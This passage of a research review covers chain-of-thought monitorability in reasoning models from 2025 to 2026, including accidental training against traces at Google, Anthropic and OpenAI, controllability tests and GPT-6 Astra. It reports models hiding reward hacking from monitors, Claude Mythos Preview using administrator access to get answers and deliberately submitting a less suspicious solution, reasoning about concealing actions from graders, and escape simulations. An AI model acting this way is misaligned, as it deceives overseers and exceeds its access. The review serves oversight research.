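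Showing only summaries of the reasoning did little to prevent copying either. Javaheri and colleagues trained small models on reasoning that another model had reconstructed from the summaries and answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. After reinforcement learning, these students did about as well as students trained on the full hidden traces. A student only has to learn from the reconstructions how to solve some harder problems, because reinforcement learning then makes it solve them more reliably. The students had at most 3 billion parameters and the tests covered only mathematics, so the result may not hold for the large programming agents that copiers are said to want most.

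The researchers could make the comparison because they had obtained the full traces of both models, which they reported to the companies. Anthropic also acknowledges that some attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning succeeded.

Even without a summary, a final response is useful training data. In their experiment with GPT-5.6-Luna, Shen and colleagues also trained a student on final responses alone (scores in percent):

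| Training data | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.2 | 15.0 |
| Final responses only | 42.8 | 23.4 |
| Final responses and reconstructed traces | 51.8 | 29.8 |

Training on final responses alone gave 64 percent of the total gain on GSM8K and 57 percent on MATH-500. These figures probably overstate how much mathematics the model learned from them. The base model scored 0.2 percent on a multiple-choice science test where guessing would give about 25 percent, so it often failed to give a usable answer, and some of the gain may come from learning the expected format. Still, a developer cannot remove the training value of its answers without making them less helpful, because a user who asks for every step of a proof needs the same text that a copier wants.

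### What readers lose

A summary protects the developer but makes the model's reasoning harder for readers to check. If a hint changed the model's answer and the summary does not mention the hint, a reader cannot tell whether the model left it out of its reasoning or the summariser dropped it. Outside researchers need the raw text to run the mention tests that Chua and Evans used, and to cut or alter a trace as Lanham and colleagues did. The developer can still run these tests, but outsiders largely cannot do the monitoring that OpenAI wanted to preserve. Willison, who builds software with language models, objected in 2024 to the decision to hide the traces.

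Altered traces could mislead readers more than summaries do, because they look like the original reasoning. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to "subtly alter" their responses to suspected copiers. A researcher who sends thousands of similar questions to test a model's faithfulness could be mistaken for a copier, and might then publish findings about text the developer had altered.

Hiding raw traces has some benefits for people other than the developers. Javaheri and colleagues cite evidence that showing summaries instead keeps models from revealing memorised passwords and access keys. Anthropic argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. In Shen and colleagues' tests, no student model responded safely to more than 22 percent of harmful requests. However, these students started from a base model and trained only on mathematics, so they had little chance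 to learn safe behaviour.

Developers can also look for copying across many requests and accounts, without changing the text. Anthropic bans networks of linked accounts and asks some users to prove their identity. Javaheri and colleagues favour this approach, but judge from published reports that it has so far mostly detected copying campaigns after they happened.

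## 2025 to 2026: reward reaches the chain of thought itself

OpenAI wanted to leave o1's reasoning untrained because a reward can change what a model writes about its behaviour without changing the behaviour. Suppose a model has to repair a program so that it passes some tests, and can cheat by making the program recognise the tests. A passing program earns 1 point. The grader also reads the trace, and deducts a point if it mentions cheating. On a hard problem, four attempts might go like this, with the last column showing the advantage that GRPO would assign:

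| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly and fails | 0 | −0.58 |
| Tries honestly and fails | 0 | −0.58 |
| Cheats and mentions it in the trace | 1 − 1 = 0 | −0.58 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1 | +1.73 |

Training discourages open cheating and honest failure equally, and only cheating that the model leaves out of its chain of thought becomes more likely. The penalty would work better if the model had to write out its plan in order to cheat, or if it often found an honest solution.

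In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied reward hacking, or earning reward in ways the designers did not intend, in programming tasks. They had noticed that models found more complex and less obvious hacks with more reinforcement learning. A monitor that read the chain of thought caught these more effectively than one that saw only the model's actions and outputs. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, a little of this training improved the model's behaviour, but with more of it the model kept cheating and stopped revealing its intent.

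In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to pass the tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its chain of thought. In the version they selected for study, 86.3 percent of solutions cheated, and the monitor caught 1.4 percent of those. They chose this version because it cheated and hid the cheating, so the figures do not show how often such training produces a model that does both.

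In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues advised developers to consider how their training choices affect monitorability. They suggested measuring monitorability during development, publishing the results and considering them when deciding whether to deploy a model. If monitorability had fallen, for example, a developer could return to an earlier version. Rewards on the text are most dangerous when they depend on whether the trace admits to something. Others are less worrying, such as the language-consistency reward that made R1's traces easier to read. The blogger thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google's stated policy, which is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal.

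### A measured effect at Google

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described an accident of this kind in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the grader's access probably caused the decline.

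The fall of 61 percent is in the use of certain words, and the number of hacks that the model admitted probably fell much less. If hacks increased in line with the features in the solutions, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end:

mentioned: 100 × 0.888 ≈ 89 at the start, 126 × 0.636 ≈ 80 at the end

not mentioned: 100 × 0.112 ≈ 11 at the start, 126 × 0.364 ≈ 46 at the end

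On these assumptions, a careful reader of the traces would still have found most of the hacks. But anyone who tracked the problem by counting suspicious words would have missed its growth and thought it was shrinking.

### Anthropic's exposed traces

Anthropic made a similar mistake with much larger models. A technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to an Anthropic risk update cited in Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A reader's comment on the article quotes a statement that the error was limited to tasks involving graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems.

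An earlier error had exposed fewer than 0.01 percent of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning to oversight during training, apparently because it had not decided whether to avoid doing so.

Redwood Research argues that checking 100 random examples of the graders' inputs would probably have revealed the larger error. With 8 percent of episodes affected, the chance of finding at least one affected episode is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or over 99.9 percent. The chance of catching the smaller error would have been about 1 percent. An automatic test could cover far more examples by altering only the trace and checking whether the reward changes. Redwood roughly estimates that one person could have set up a reliable process in a couple of weeks.

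Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes the model's reasoning as generally legible and predictive of its actions, but acknowledges that the incident could have influenced how the model uses its reasoning. To test whether the reasoning text contained a hidden code, Anthropic fine-tuned one copy of the base model on 9,000 mathematics traces from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and another copy on paraphrases of them. Paraphrasing should have destroyed most of any information hidden in the original wording, but the two copies performed about equally well.

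This test cannot detect information that the model leaves out. Anthropic used tools that interpret internal vectors and found a few training episodes in which the model reasoned about how a grader would score its work without writing any of this down. In one of them, the unwritten reasoning was about how to hide certain actions from the grader.

The exposure had evidently not removed every incriminating statement from the traces. In one test, Mythos Preview used administrator access to find the correct answers and trained unfairly accurate prediction models on them. It wrote in its reasoning that a prediction error near zero would look suspicious, and submitted a less accurate but still unfair solution. To find out whether the exposure removed any such statements, Anthropic would need a comparison like Google's, with a similar model trained without it.

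### What OpenAI's evidence excludes

In its article on Anthropic, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning free from such pressure. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same mistake in models up to GPT-5.4. It had built a system to detect grading of the chain of thought, and a scan of past training runs found language-model graders that could read that reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader graded 1.5 percent of the attempts.

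OpenAI concluded that the accident probably did no substantial harm, and showed a draft to Redwood Research, which mostly agreed. OpenAI's two main arguments were that giving the graders access to the traces had no easily measured effect on the rewards, and that the models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the score was unaffected, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

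This evidence makes a large effect unlikely, and Redwood Research estimated that it removed 80 percent of the concern that the accident would otherwise have added. The evidence doesn't rule out an effect too small to show up in the graders' scores but large enough to matter over a long training run.

OpenAI's measurements could have missed such an effect. Graders with and without access to the traces agreed about as often as two graders without access whose instructions differed slightly. If those two disagreed 3 percent of the time, which Redwood considers plausible, a further 1 percent of disagreement caused by the traces could go unnoticed. OpenAI keeps the scale of its training secret, but Redwood's illustration assumes ten trillion tokens:

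10¹³ tokens × 0.015 graded with access × 0.01 scored differently = 1.5 × 10⁹ tokens

Redwood thinks even this small fraction may amount to more reinforcement learning than almost any published study has used to test how quickly training damages monitorability. The comparison assumes that weak pressure on many attempts has the same effect as strong pressure on a few. This is true for a simple policy gradient with small steps, but may not be true for real training.

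The monitorability score could also miss the damage. In Redwood's example, a model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1 percent of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers its score only in those. They would make up 0.015 × 0.001 of all attempts, or 15 in a million. (The review's figure is ten times as high because of an arithmetic error.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing the rest of its reasoning. A monitor would probably still detect it if the model planned a harmful action, but the developer would lose an early sign that something was wrong. Redwood put the chance that OpenAI's accident suppressed such statements at about 3 percent.

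OpenAI had also run experiments in which it deliberately graded the chain of thought. In all but one, it graded more samples than it had for any released model, and the properties it measured did not change. Redwood finds this convincing for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but points out that rare admissions of bad intentions might respond to grading at a different rate.

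Google's small run shows that even a little training can be unsafe if the reward responds strongly to the chain of thought. OpenAI's graders apparently responded weakly or not at all, which is more reassuring than the low share of affected attempts. For the same reason, Anthropic's 8 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much the exposed chain of thought changed the rewards.

### Pressure through the output

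Training can change the trace even when the grader sees only the final message. Suppose a model often takes a forbidden shortcut, and admits it in the final message 80 percent of the time when its trace mentions the shortcut and 20 percent of the time when the trace does not. If the grader deducts a point for an admission, attempts whose traces mention the shortcut lose 0.8 points on average, and the others lose 0.2. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit, including those in the trace, so training makes traces that mention the shortcut less likely.

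Spillover can also happen because the same parameters produce the trace and the final message. If training teaches a model to leave something out of its messages, the model may leave it out of its reasoning too. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that this affected Claude more than the accidents did. Greenblatt thinks Claude models write down considerably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, partly because they don't distinguish strongly between the space for thinking and the final output. Outsiders cannot inspect the training, so this is a guess.

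Anwar and colleagues cite work by Hadida and colleagues, who found that obfuscation learned from rewards on outputs can generalise to tasks the model had not trained on. They also reproduced an experiment by Haskins and colleagues that used no reward. Fine-tuning on invented documents taught GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to conceal product defects from customers. Further documents described a monitor that would read the model's reasoning and have the model shut down for planning concealment. The model denied defects in 55.6 percent of relevant conversations. The monitor caught only 39.5 percent of these denials, although none of the documents contained examples of disguised reasoning.

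Keeping graders away from the trace is therefore not enough to keep it informative. Redwood Research thinks spillover or fine-tuning on earlier models' output could plausibly have done more damage than OpenAI's accident, and that critics should not focus too much on direct training against the chain of thought.

### When ordinary training helps

Reinforcement learning can also make traces more informative without rewarding informativeness. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, using GRPO with rewards only for accuracy and format. The researchers mostly tested whether a monitor could tell from the trace when a hint had influenced the answer. For example, a monitor would score 0.64 if it was right in 80 percent of the cases where the hint had influenced the answer and 80 percent of the cases where it hadn't. The table shows how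 the score changed, averaged over both models.

| Training data | Largest gain in the first 300 steps | Further change up to step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All domains | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All domains except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the gain came early, as in Anthropic's experiment, where outcome-based training at first made Claude acknowledge hints more often. Choosing the best result from the first 300 steps also inflates that column somewhat. The gain depended on the data. Training Qwen3-4B on science lowered its score slightly on science questions and greatly on programming questions. Allowing longer responses during training could reduce the gain even when it improved performance, and very difficult training problems gave almost no gain.

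Instruction-following tasks, in which a program checks whether a response meets stated requirements, also helped when the researchers added them later. Qwen3-4B reached a peak score of 0.639 after 600 steps on the other domains and another 600 on instruction following, compared with 0.542 without such tasks. For the smaller model, the figures were 0.566 and 0.420. The models trained in two stages had 1,200 steps and the others 800, so some of the difference may come from the additional training.

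Models that improved at the tasks did not reliably become easier to monitor. Higher monitorability was associated with less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, but often with less attention from the answer to the reasoning. Because the hints were in the prompt, the models may only have become more likely to mention them. That helps a monitor in these tests, but it does not mean that the answers depended more on the written steps.

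### Rewarding informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues tried to improve monitorability directly without training against a monitor. They reward a trace for making the model's own output more predictable. If the model writes traces z₁ to z_n for question x, a trace z followed by output o earns

r = (1/|o|) [ log p(o | x, z) − log( (1/n) Σₖ p(o | x, zₖ) ) ]

where |o| is the output's length in tokens. Suppose there are two traces, and the one-token output "11" has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after the other. The reward is log(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.59. If "11" were equally likely after both traces, the reward would be 0, because knowing which trace the model wrote would not help to predict the output.

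A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code, for example one in which "wait" stands for 11. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalise the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace. They also concentrate training on the least informative traces, since a few could reveal nothing even when the average is high.

They first applied the method to the Qwen model that had learned to cheat and hide it. The table gives percentages.

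| Training | Solutions that cheat | Pass hidden tests | Cheating caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Reward without the penalty | 10.7 | 20.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 |
| Reward with the penalty | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |

With the full method, the monitor still missed more than 60 percent of the remaining cheating. But the model cheated much less, so undetected cheating fell from about 85 to 17 percent of all solutions. Most of the improvement in behaviour came from the model writing different traces, which would have led it to write correct code even before this training. Much of the method's success therefore came from replacing cheating with correct solutions, and only part came from the model disclosing its cheating.

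For the customer-service model, denials of defects fell from 55.6 to 24.5 percent, and the monitor caught 93.1 percent of the rest. The model had disclosed defects 98.8 percent of the time before it learned from the documents to conceal them, so the later training did not fully restore its honesty.

Anwar and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-120B with a length penalty to shorten its traces. Another model rated how complete and understandable the reasoning was, and the average rating on GPQA Diamond fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their method recovered 56 percent of this loss while keeping 80 percent of the reduction in length. On AIME, it recovered 24 percent of the loss and kept 73 percent of the reduction. The losses were small, so even the 56 percent recovery was a gain of less than 0.2 points.

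The method also helped with a model that nobody had deliberately made harder to monitor. A monitor read a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and predicted whether the model's response would be safe. With the method, the monitor's balanced accuracy rose from 63.8 to 74.6 percent. However, the method can make reasoning much longer. For GPT-OSS-120B without a length penalty, the average trace on GPQA Diamond grew from 71 to 115 sentences in one setting. The share of traces with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose only from 41.9 to 45.5 percent, an increase that could be due to chance.

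### Reasoning that only looks open

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, trained models to describe how information such as a suggested answer affected them. They point out that a common way of scoring such training can overstate its success. A model may give the suggested answer because of the suggestion or because it would have chosen it anyway, and a monitor's correct detections could belong mostly to either group. Let p₁ and p₀ be the rates of the suggested answer with and without the suggestion, and let t be the share of the suggested answers for which the monitor reports an influence. With R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, the monitor's detection rate for answers that the suggestion really caused lies between

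max(0, (t + R − 1)/R) and min(1, t/R)

The usual score uses only the upper limit. Suppose p₁ is 0.5, p₀ is 0.1 and t is 0.4. R is 0.8, and the true detection rate is between 25 and 50 percent. If training raises p₀ to 0.2 and changes nothing else, the range becomes 0 to 67 percent, so the usual score rises even though the monitor reports an influence no more often than before.

Fu and colleagues tested three kinds of training on tasks with suggested answers, added evidence, and incentives to deceive or underperform. The three were fine-tuning on reasoning from a copy of the model with extra guidance, on-policy distillation from the same kind of copy, and reinforcement learning with a language model as judge. Scores based on the upper and lower limits generally improved across several models and monitors. But on logic questions with a suggested answer, on-policy distillation raised Qwen3.5-4B's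 score by 12.45 points at the upper limit and lowered it by 6.22 at the lower limit, so it is unclear whether monitoring improved there.

Training a model to describe what influenced its answers can also produce plausible but wrong descriptions. In the fine-tuning method, the guided copy explains how it used a suggestion or why it rejected it, and another model screens out unclear or inconsistent explanations. An explanation can pass this check without describing what actually caused the answer, much as STaR's rationales could justify an answer that the model already had.

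Anwar and colleagues do not reward any particular statement, but they acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model will not write reasoning that looks open while keeping the ability to hide some of it. After accounting for length, they found no meaningful increase on GPQA in the model's ability to control what its trace contains. They have not yet tested whether the improvements survive further training or pressure to evade a monitor.

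## 2025 to 2026: how much the traces of frontier models reveal

A developer can notice that traces have become less informative only by measuring them the same way in successive models. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed a standard method in the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, which the company announced in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. A second language model, the monitor, reads a trace and predicts something about the first model's behaviour. The researchers compare the prediction with what the model did.

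*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which reuses six of OpenAI's evaluations, describes three kinds of test. In an intervention test, researchers run the same question with and without an added influence, such as a hint, and the monitor must judge from the trace whether the influence affected the response. A process test uses problems that require known steps, such as physics questions annotated with the theorems they need, and checks whether the trace shows those steps. In an outcome-property test, the monitor must predict a feature of the final response, such as whether it is safe, without seeing the response.

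The score is the true positive rate times the true negative rate, as in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. If a monitor catches 90 percent of the cases in which a hint changed the answer and clears 80 percent of the others, it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every trace scores 0 because its true negative rate is 0. One that flags traces at random with probability q scores q(1 − q), which is at most 0.25.

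A monitor can score well and still raise mostly false alarms, because the formula doesn't include how common the behaviour is. If 100 of 100,000 traces contained misbehaviour, the monitor above would catch 90 of them and wrongly flag 19,980 other traces, so only about one flag in 220 would be correct.

In intervention tests, a hint can also seem to change an answer by chance. A model that gives the hinted answer half the time anyway might give it in three of four attempts with the hint and one of four without. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's test data in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, along with a correction for this noise based on cross-fitting. The correction uses one part of the data to choose which questions to keep and another to calculate the estimate, so the same lucky run cannot affect both.

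OpenAI found most frontier models fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Monitors that read the chain of thought did better than monitors that saw only actions and outputs, and longer traces were generally easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning did not materially lower monitorability at the scale OpenAI was then using. This result is compatible with *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, where most of the gain in monitorability came early in training and later changes were small.

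Model size affects how much a trace reveals because a large model can often reach an answer with little writing. A developer can instead run a smaller model for longer, match the large model's results and get a trace that is easier to monitor. This costs more. If the small model costs a fifth as much per token but writes eight times as many tokens, the bill rises by 60 percent. According to Inc. Russia, the extra expense and delay are a heavy burden for companies that handle millions of requests.

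### Instructions that models could not follow

These scores come from models that had no particular reason to change what they wrote in their traces. In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI and several universities tested whether models could change their traces if they tried. They measured this controllability by giving a model a problem and an instruction about its reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid a certain word or add a given word to every sentence. Their test suite, CoT-Control, contains over 13,000 such tasks built from existing benchmarks in science, general knowledge, tool use and programming.

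OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports results for 13 models. Current frontier models followed instructions about their reasoning between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of the time. (The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives 36.1 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model that OpenAI's range may leave out.) The same models followed comparable instructions about their final output between 37.8 and 69.3 percent of the time, so they understood the instructions. GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR" but used it, noted the mistake in its trace, and then used it four more times.

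Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control, though the effect tapered off. Longer reasoning and RLVR both reduced control. The score of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, fell by more than a factor of ten during RLVR on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised scores by up to four percentage points. An automated search found prompts that gave models more control, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

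OpenAI considered this good news, because a model that cannot keep a single word out of its trace probably cannot keep a plan out of it either. It acknowledged that the test uses harmless instructions from a user and that a model with a goal of its own might behave differently, and it described the measure as an early warning. OpenAI began publishing controllability scores with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which scored 0.3 percent on traces of 10,000 characters.

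The link between control and monitoring is also weaker than the argument implies. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared the two across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the instruction the models had to follow and the monitorability test used. A model's ability to write in lowercase may have little to do with whether it can leave out a motive.

### GPT-6 Astra

The early warning came six months later, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives the controllability figures from the model's system card, the document on testing that accompanies a release. The figures cover traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

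The last column of the table is a rough calculation. It assumes that such a trace has 50 sentences and that a model has the same independent chance of breaking the instruction in each one.

| Model | Traces that followed the instruction (%) | Implied chance of a slip per sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1 | 3.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9 | 1.0 |

On these assumptions, Astra slips about an eighth as often as GPT-5.5 Thinking, a large improvement but smaller than the rise from 1.7 to 60.9 percent suggests. Comparisons also need traces of similar length, because over 500 sentences Astra's chance of never slipping would be 0.609¹⁰, or under 1 percent.

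The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the matched comparison understates the change, because Astra also needs fewer tokens for the same work. It adds that earlier Claude models had more control than OpenAI's, perhaps because Anthropic accidentally graded their reasoning, and that Astra has caught up.

Astra also did worse on OpenAI's standard monitorability tests. According to the system card, as quoted in the essay, its chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour. On some tests, though, Astra stayed close to GPT-5.6 Sol or scored almost perfectly. It also seemed unable to make itself more monitorable when asked to, which is odd given how much control it has over its text.

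OpenAI monitors Astra with a system that sees both its reasoning and its actions. Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at the company, wrote that such monitors still worked reliably. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning needed for a task in unrelated text, and concluded that the danger may be largely limited to things Astra can do without writing any reasoning.

*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that this doesn't follow, because a trace can help with a task without containing anything incriminating. Bürger and colleagues' thyroid experiment supports the objection, since the patient's sex influenced diagnoses but was hardly mentioned.

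Lower monitorability also makes other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra triggered roughly half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Either better behaviour or poorer detection would produce that result. If both models misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor caught 80 of Sol's cases and 40 of Astra's, the number of flags would halve with no change in behaviour. OpenAI's evidence that its full monitors still work makes poorer detection a less likely explanation, but the flag counts alone cannot rule it out.

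OpenAI wrote that if later models showed similar declines, it would soon be much less confident that it could detect many forms of misbehaviour. It promised not to accept further losses beyond a limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it did not say what the limit was.

### Four possible causes

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studies what changed between GPT-5 and Astra. It measures how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training data written by other models affect no-CoT capability and controllability. No-CoT capability, which is what a model can do without a chain of thought, determines how much the model has to write. Controllability determines how far it can choose what it writes.

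Pretraining affects no-CoT capability. The study found that models whose base model has lower perplexity can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not trained on, and its logarithm is the fine-tuning loss averaged over tokens. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists values of this logarithm that OpenAI has disclosed: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that produced important results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct next token (its geometric mean) rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for the later model.

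The link probably exists because people leave out steps when they write. A web page may state that 12 × 34 = 408 without showing 48 + 360. To predict "408" well, a base model has to do the multiplication in a few runs with no intermediate text, and training it to reduce perplexity further rewards more calculation of this kind. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence for the correlation and calls on all frontier developers to publish both figures for their models.

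However, perplexity does not determine a model's overall ability, as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, pointed out on 4 December in a reply to OpenAI. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports the figures he used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index by the research group Epoch AI.

| Model | Log-perplexity of base model | Capability index |
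|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Kaplan used these numbers to argue that a limit on perplexity would be a poor speed limit for AI. The source of an improvement may also matter for monitoring, because long written reasoning leaves text for a monitor to read and better pretraining may not. From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points with almost no change in the base model, mostly because OpenAI trained the later models to reason at length in writing. GPT-4.5 gained 10 points through better pretraining and wrote no reasoning trace. Kaplan accepted that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning internally.

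In OpenAI's study, some architectural changes also improved reasoning without a chain of thought, which is expected because they let a model compute more before producing each token.

Reinforcement learning and model-generated data mainly affected controllability, and both could increase it. Model-generated data may do so through imitation. A student model fine-tuned on text in which another model carefully follows instructions about form could learn the same habit, and may then apply it to its own reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests another possible cause, which it says OpenAI has neglected: pretraining data now include many discussions of how developers read chains of thought. This is worth testing, given the experiment in which invented documents about a monitor led GPT-OSS-120B to disguise its reasoning.

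### Why reinforcement learning now has the opposite effect

In results from March, reinforcement learning reduced controllability. But in September, Korbak wrote that controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. In November, OpenAI also reported that reinforcement learning could increase controllability.

The two results involve very different training. The March experiment rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model only for correct mathematics, not for following instructions about style. A model that learns to concentrate on the solution may lose any ability it had to follow such instructions.

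Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that current models reason in more complex environments than o1-preview did, and that their reasoning is increasingly mixed with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to separate the text it supervises from the text it means to leave unsupervised. A model that learns to control its messages may also learn to control its reasoning, much as obfuscation can spread from outputs to traces.

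Pachocki also wrote that models are getting better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning. A more capable model can more easily follow a side instruction while it solves a problem. This would explain the strong correlation Korbak found between controllability and capability without chain of thought across several generations of models. The effect of reinforcement learning on controllability therefore probably depends on the model's ability and on what the training rewards, though how much each contributes is still unclear.

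OpenAI cautions that no-CoT capability and controllability are imperfect proxies for monitorability. According to Inc. Russia, models with more control over their traces were no better at avoiding monitoring in some of the study's tests. OpenAI still concluded that the proxies together indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they get more intelligent.

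### Findings from the UK institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests models before release, independently came to a similar view. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI anticipated when it warned of this in May.

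The Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) summarises the main results. Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any steps. These problems would take a strong student several times as long as the hardest ones earlier models could solve this way. Recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. That difficulty is roughly what the sentence-by-sentence calculation above would predict. Researchers also ran simulations in which they told models to break out of a restricted environment. Monitors that saw only the models' actions missed more of the attempts by recent models than of those by earlier models.

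AISI gave no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use. In its earlier assessment for Astra's system card, it also warned that the mathematics result might be inflated, because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

In one of AISI's tests, a monitor missed more violations when it could read the full trace. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes the test as a security simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19 percent of violations when it saw only the record of actions and 51 percent when it also received the full trace. A plausible account of why an action was acceptable may have persuaded it. AISI also points out that models from the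 same family can share blind spots. At OpenAI's request, it had temporarily used only OpenAI's models to process full traces. AISI says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

OpenAI did not publish the number of cases or explain the result, so it may not hold for other monitors. It conflicts with OpenAI's 2025 finding that monitors do better with the chain of thought than without it. A particular monitor can judge less accurately with a trace even when the trace contains more evidence.

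Traces still reveal things that actions cannot. In another study from November, also reported by Exame, OpenAI counted how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. They did so in 57 to 83.7 percent of attempts at one test, depending on the model, and in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real programming sessions examined. These results raise doubts about the tests, since a model that suspects an evaluation may write differently from one that does not.

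### The dispute over recurrent depth

Shortly before Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, meaning it runs some of its layers more than once before producing a token, as Huginn does. The site also reported that the technique would make models reveal less of their thinking. *Astra is hard to monitor* collects alarmed reactions from safety researchers, including Ryan Greenblatt's statement that this may be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

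Greenblatt acknowledged that recurrence seemed limited and that Astra would still depend on written reasoning. The larger worry was that models might eventually do nearly all their reasoning in vectors. Once a company has an architecture that can loop, it can add more rounds, and if more rounds give better results, competitors will be tempted to do the same. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, warned that OpenAI would be able to increase recurrence massively.

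Pachocki replied within hours that the computation depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He wanted to prevent confused reporting from setting off a race to unmonitorable models. Korbak and another OpenAI researcher, Micah Carroll, also denied that Astra reasons in vectors instead of text.

Doubling a model's depth by looping adds far less consecutive computation than written steps do. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* estimates that a modern frontier model has around 100 layers. Doubling that would allow 200 consecutive layers of computation before a token, while a trace of 1,000 tokens already allows about 100,000 without any looping. One critic of the alarm, who posts as xuan, said the equivalent of about 100 full runs of the model per token would be a reason to worry more. After Pachocki's reply, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures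 Project, who had called the news very bad if true, said the architecture was less bad than expected.

But depth sets only an upper limit on what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and models may be far below that limit. Deng and colleagues raised GPT-2 Small's accuracy on nine-digit multiplication from 0 to 99 percent without adding a layer. Pachocki's figure therefore makes it less likely that architecture caused most of the decline, but it does not show that Astra's traces are as informative as earlier models' traces.

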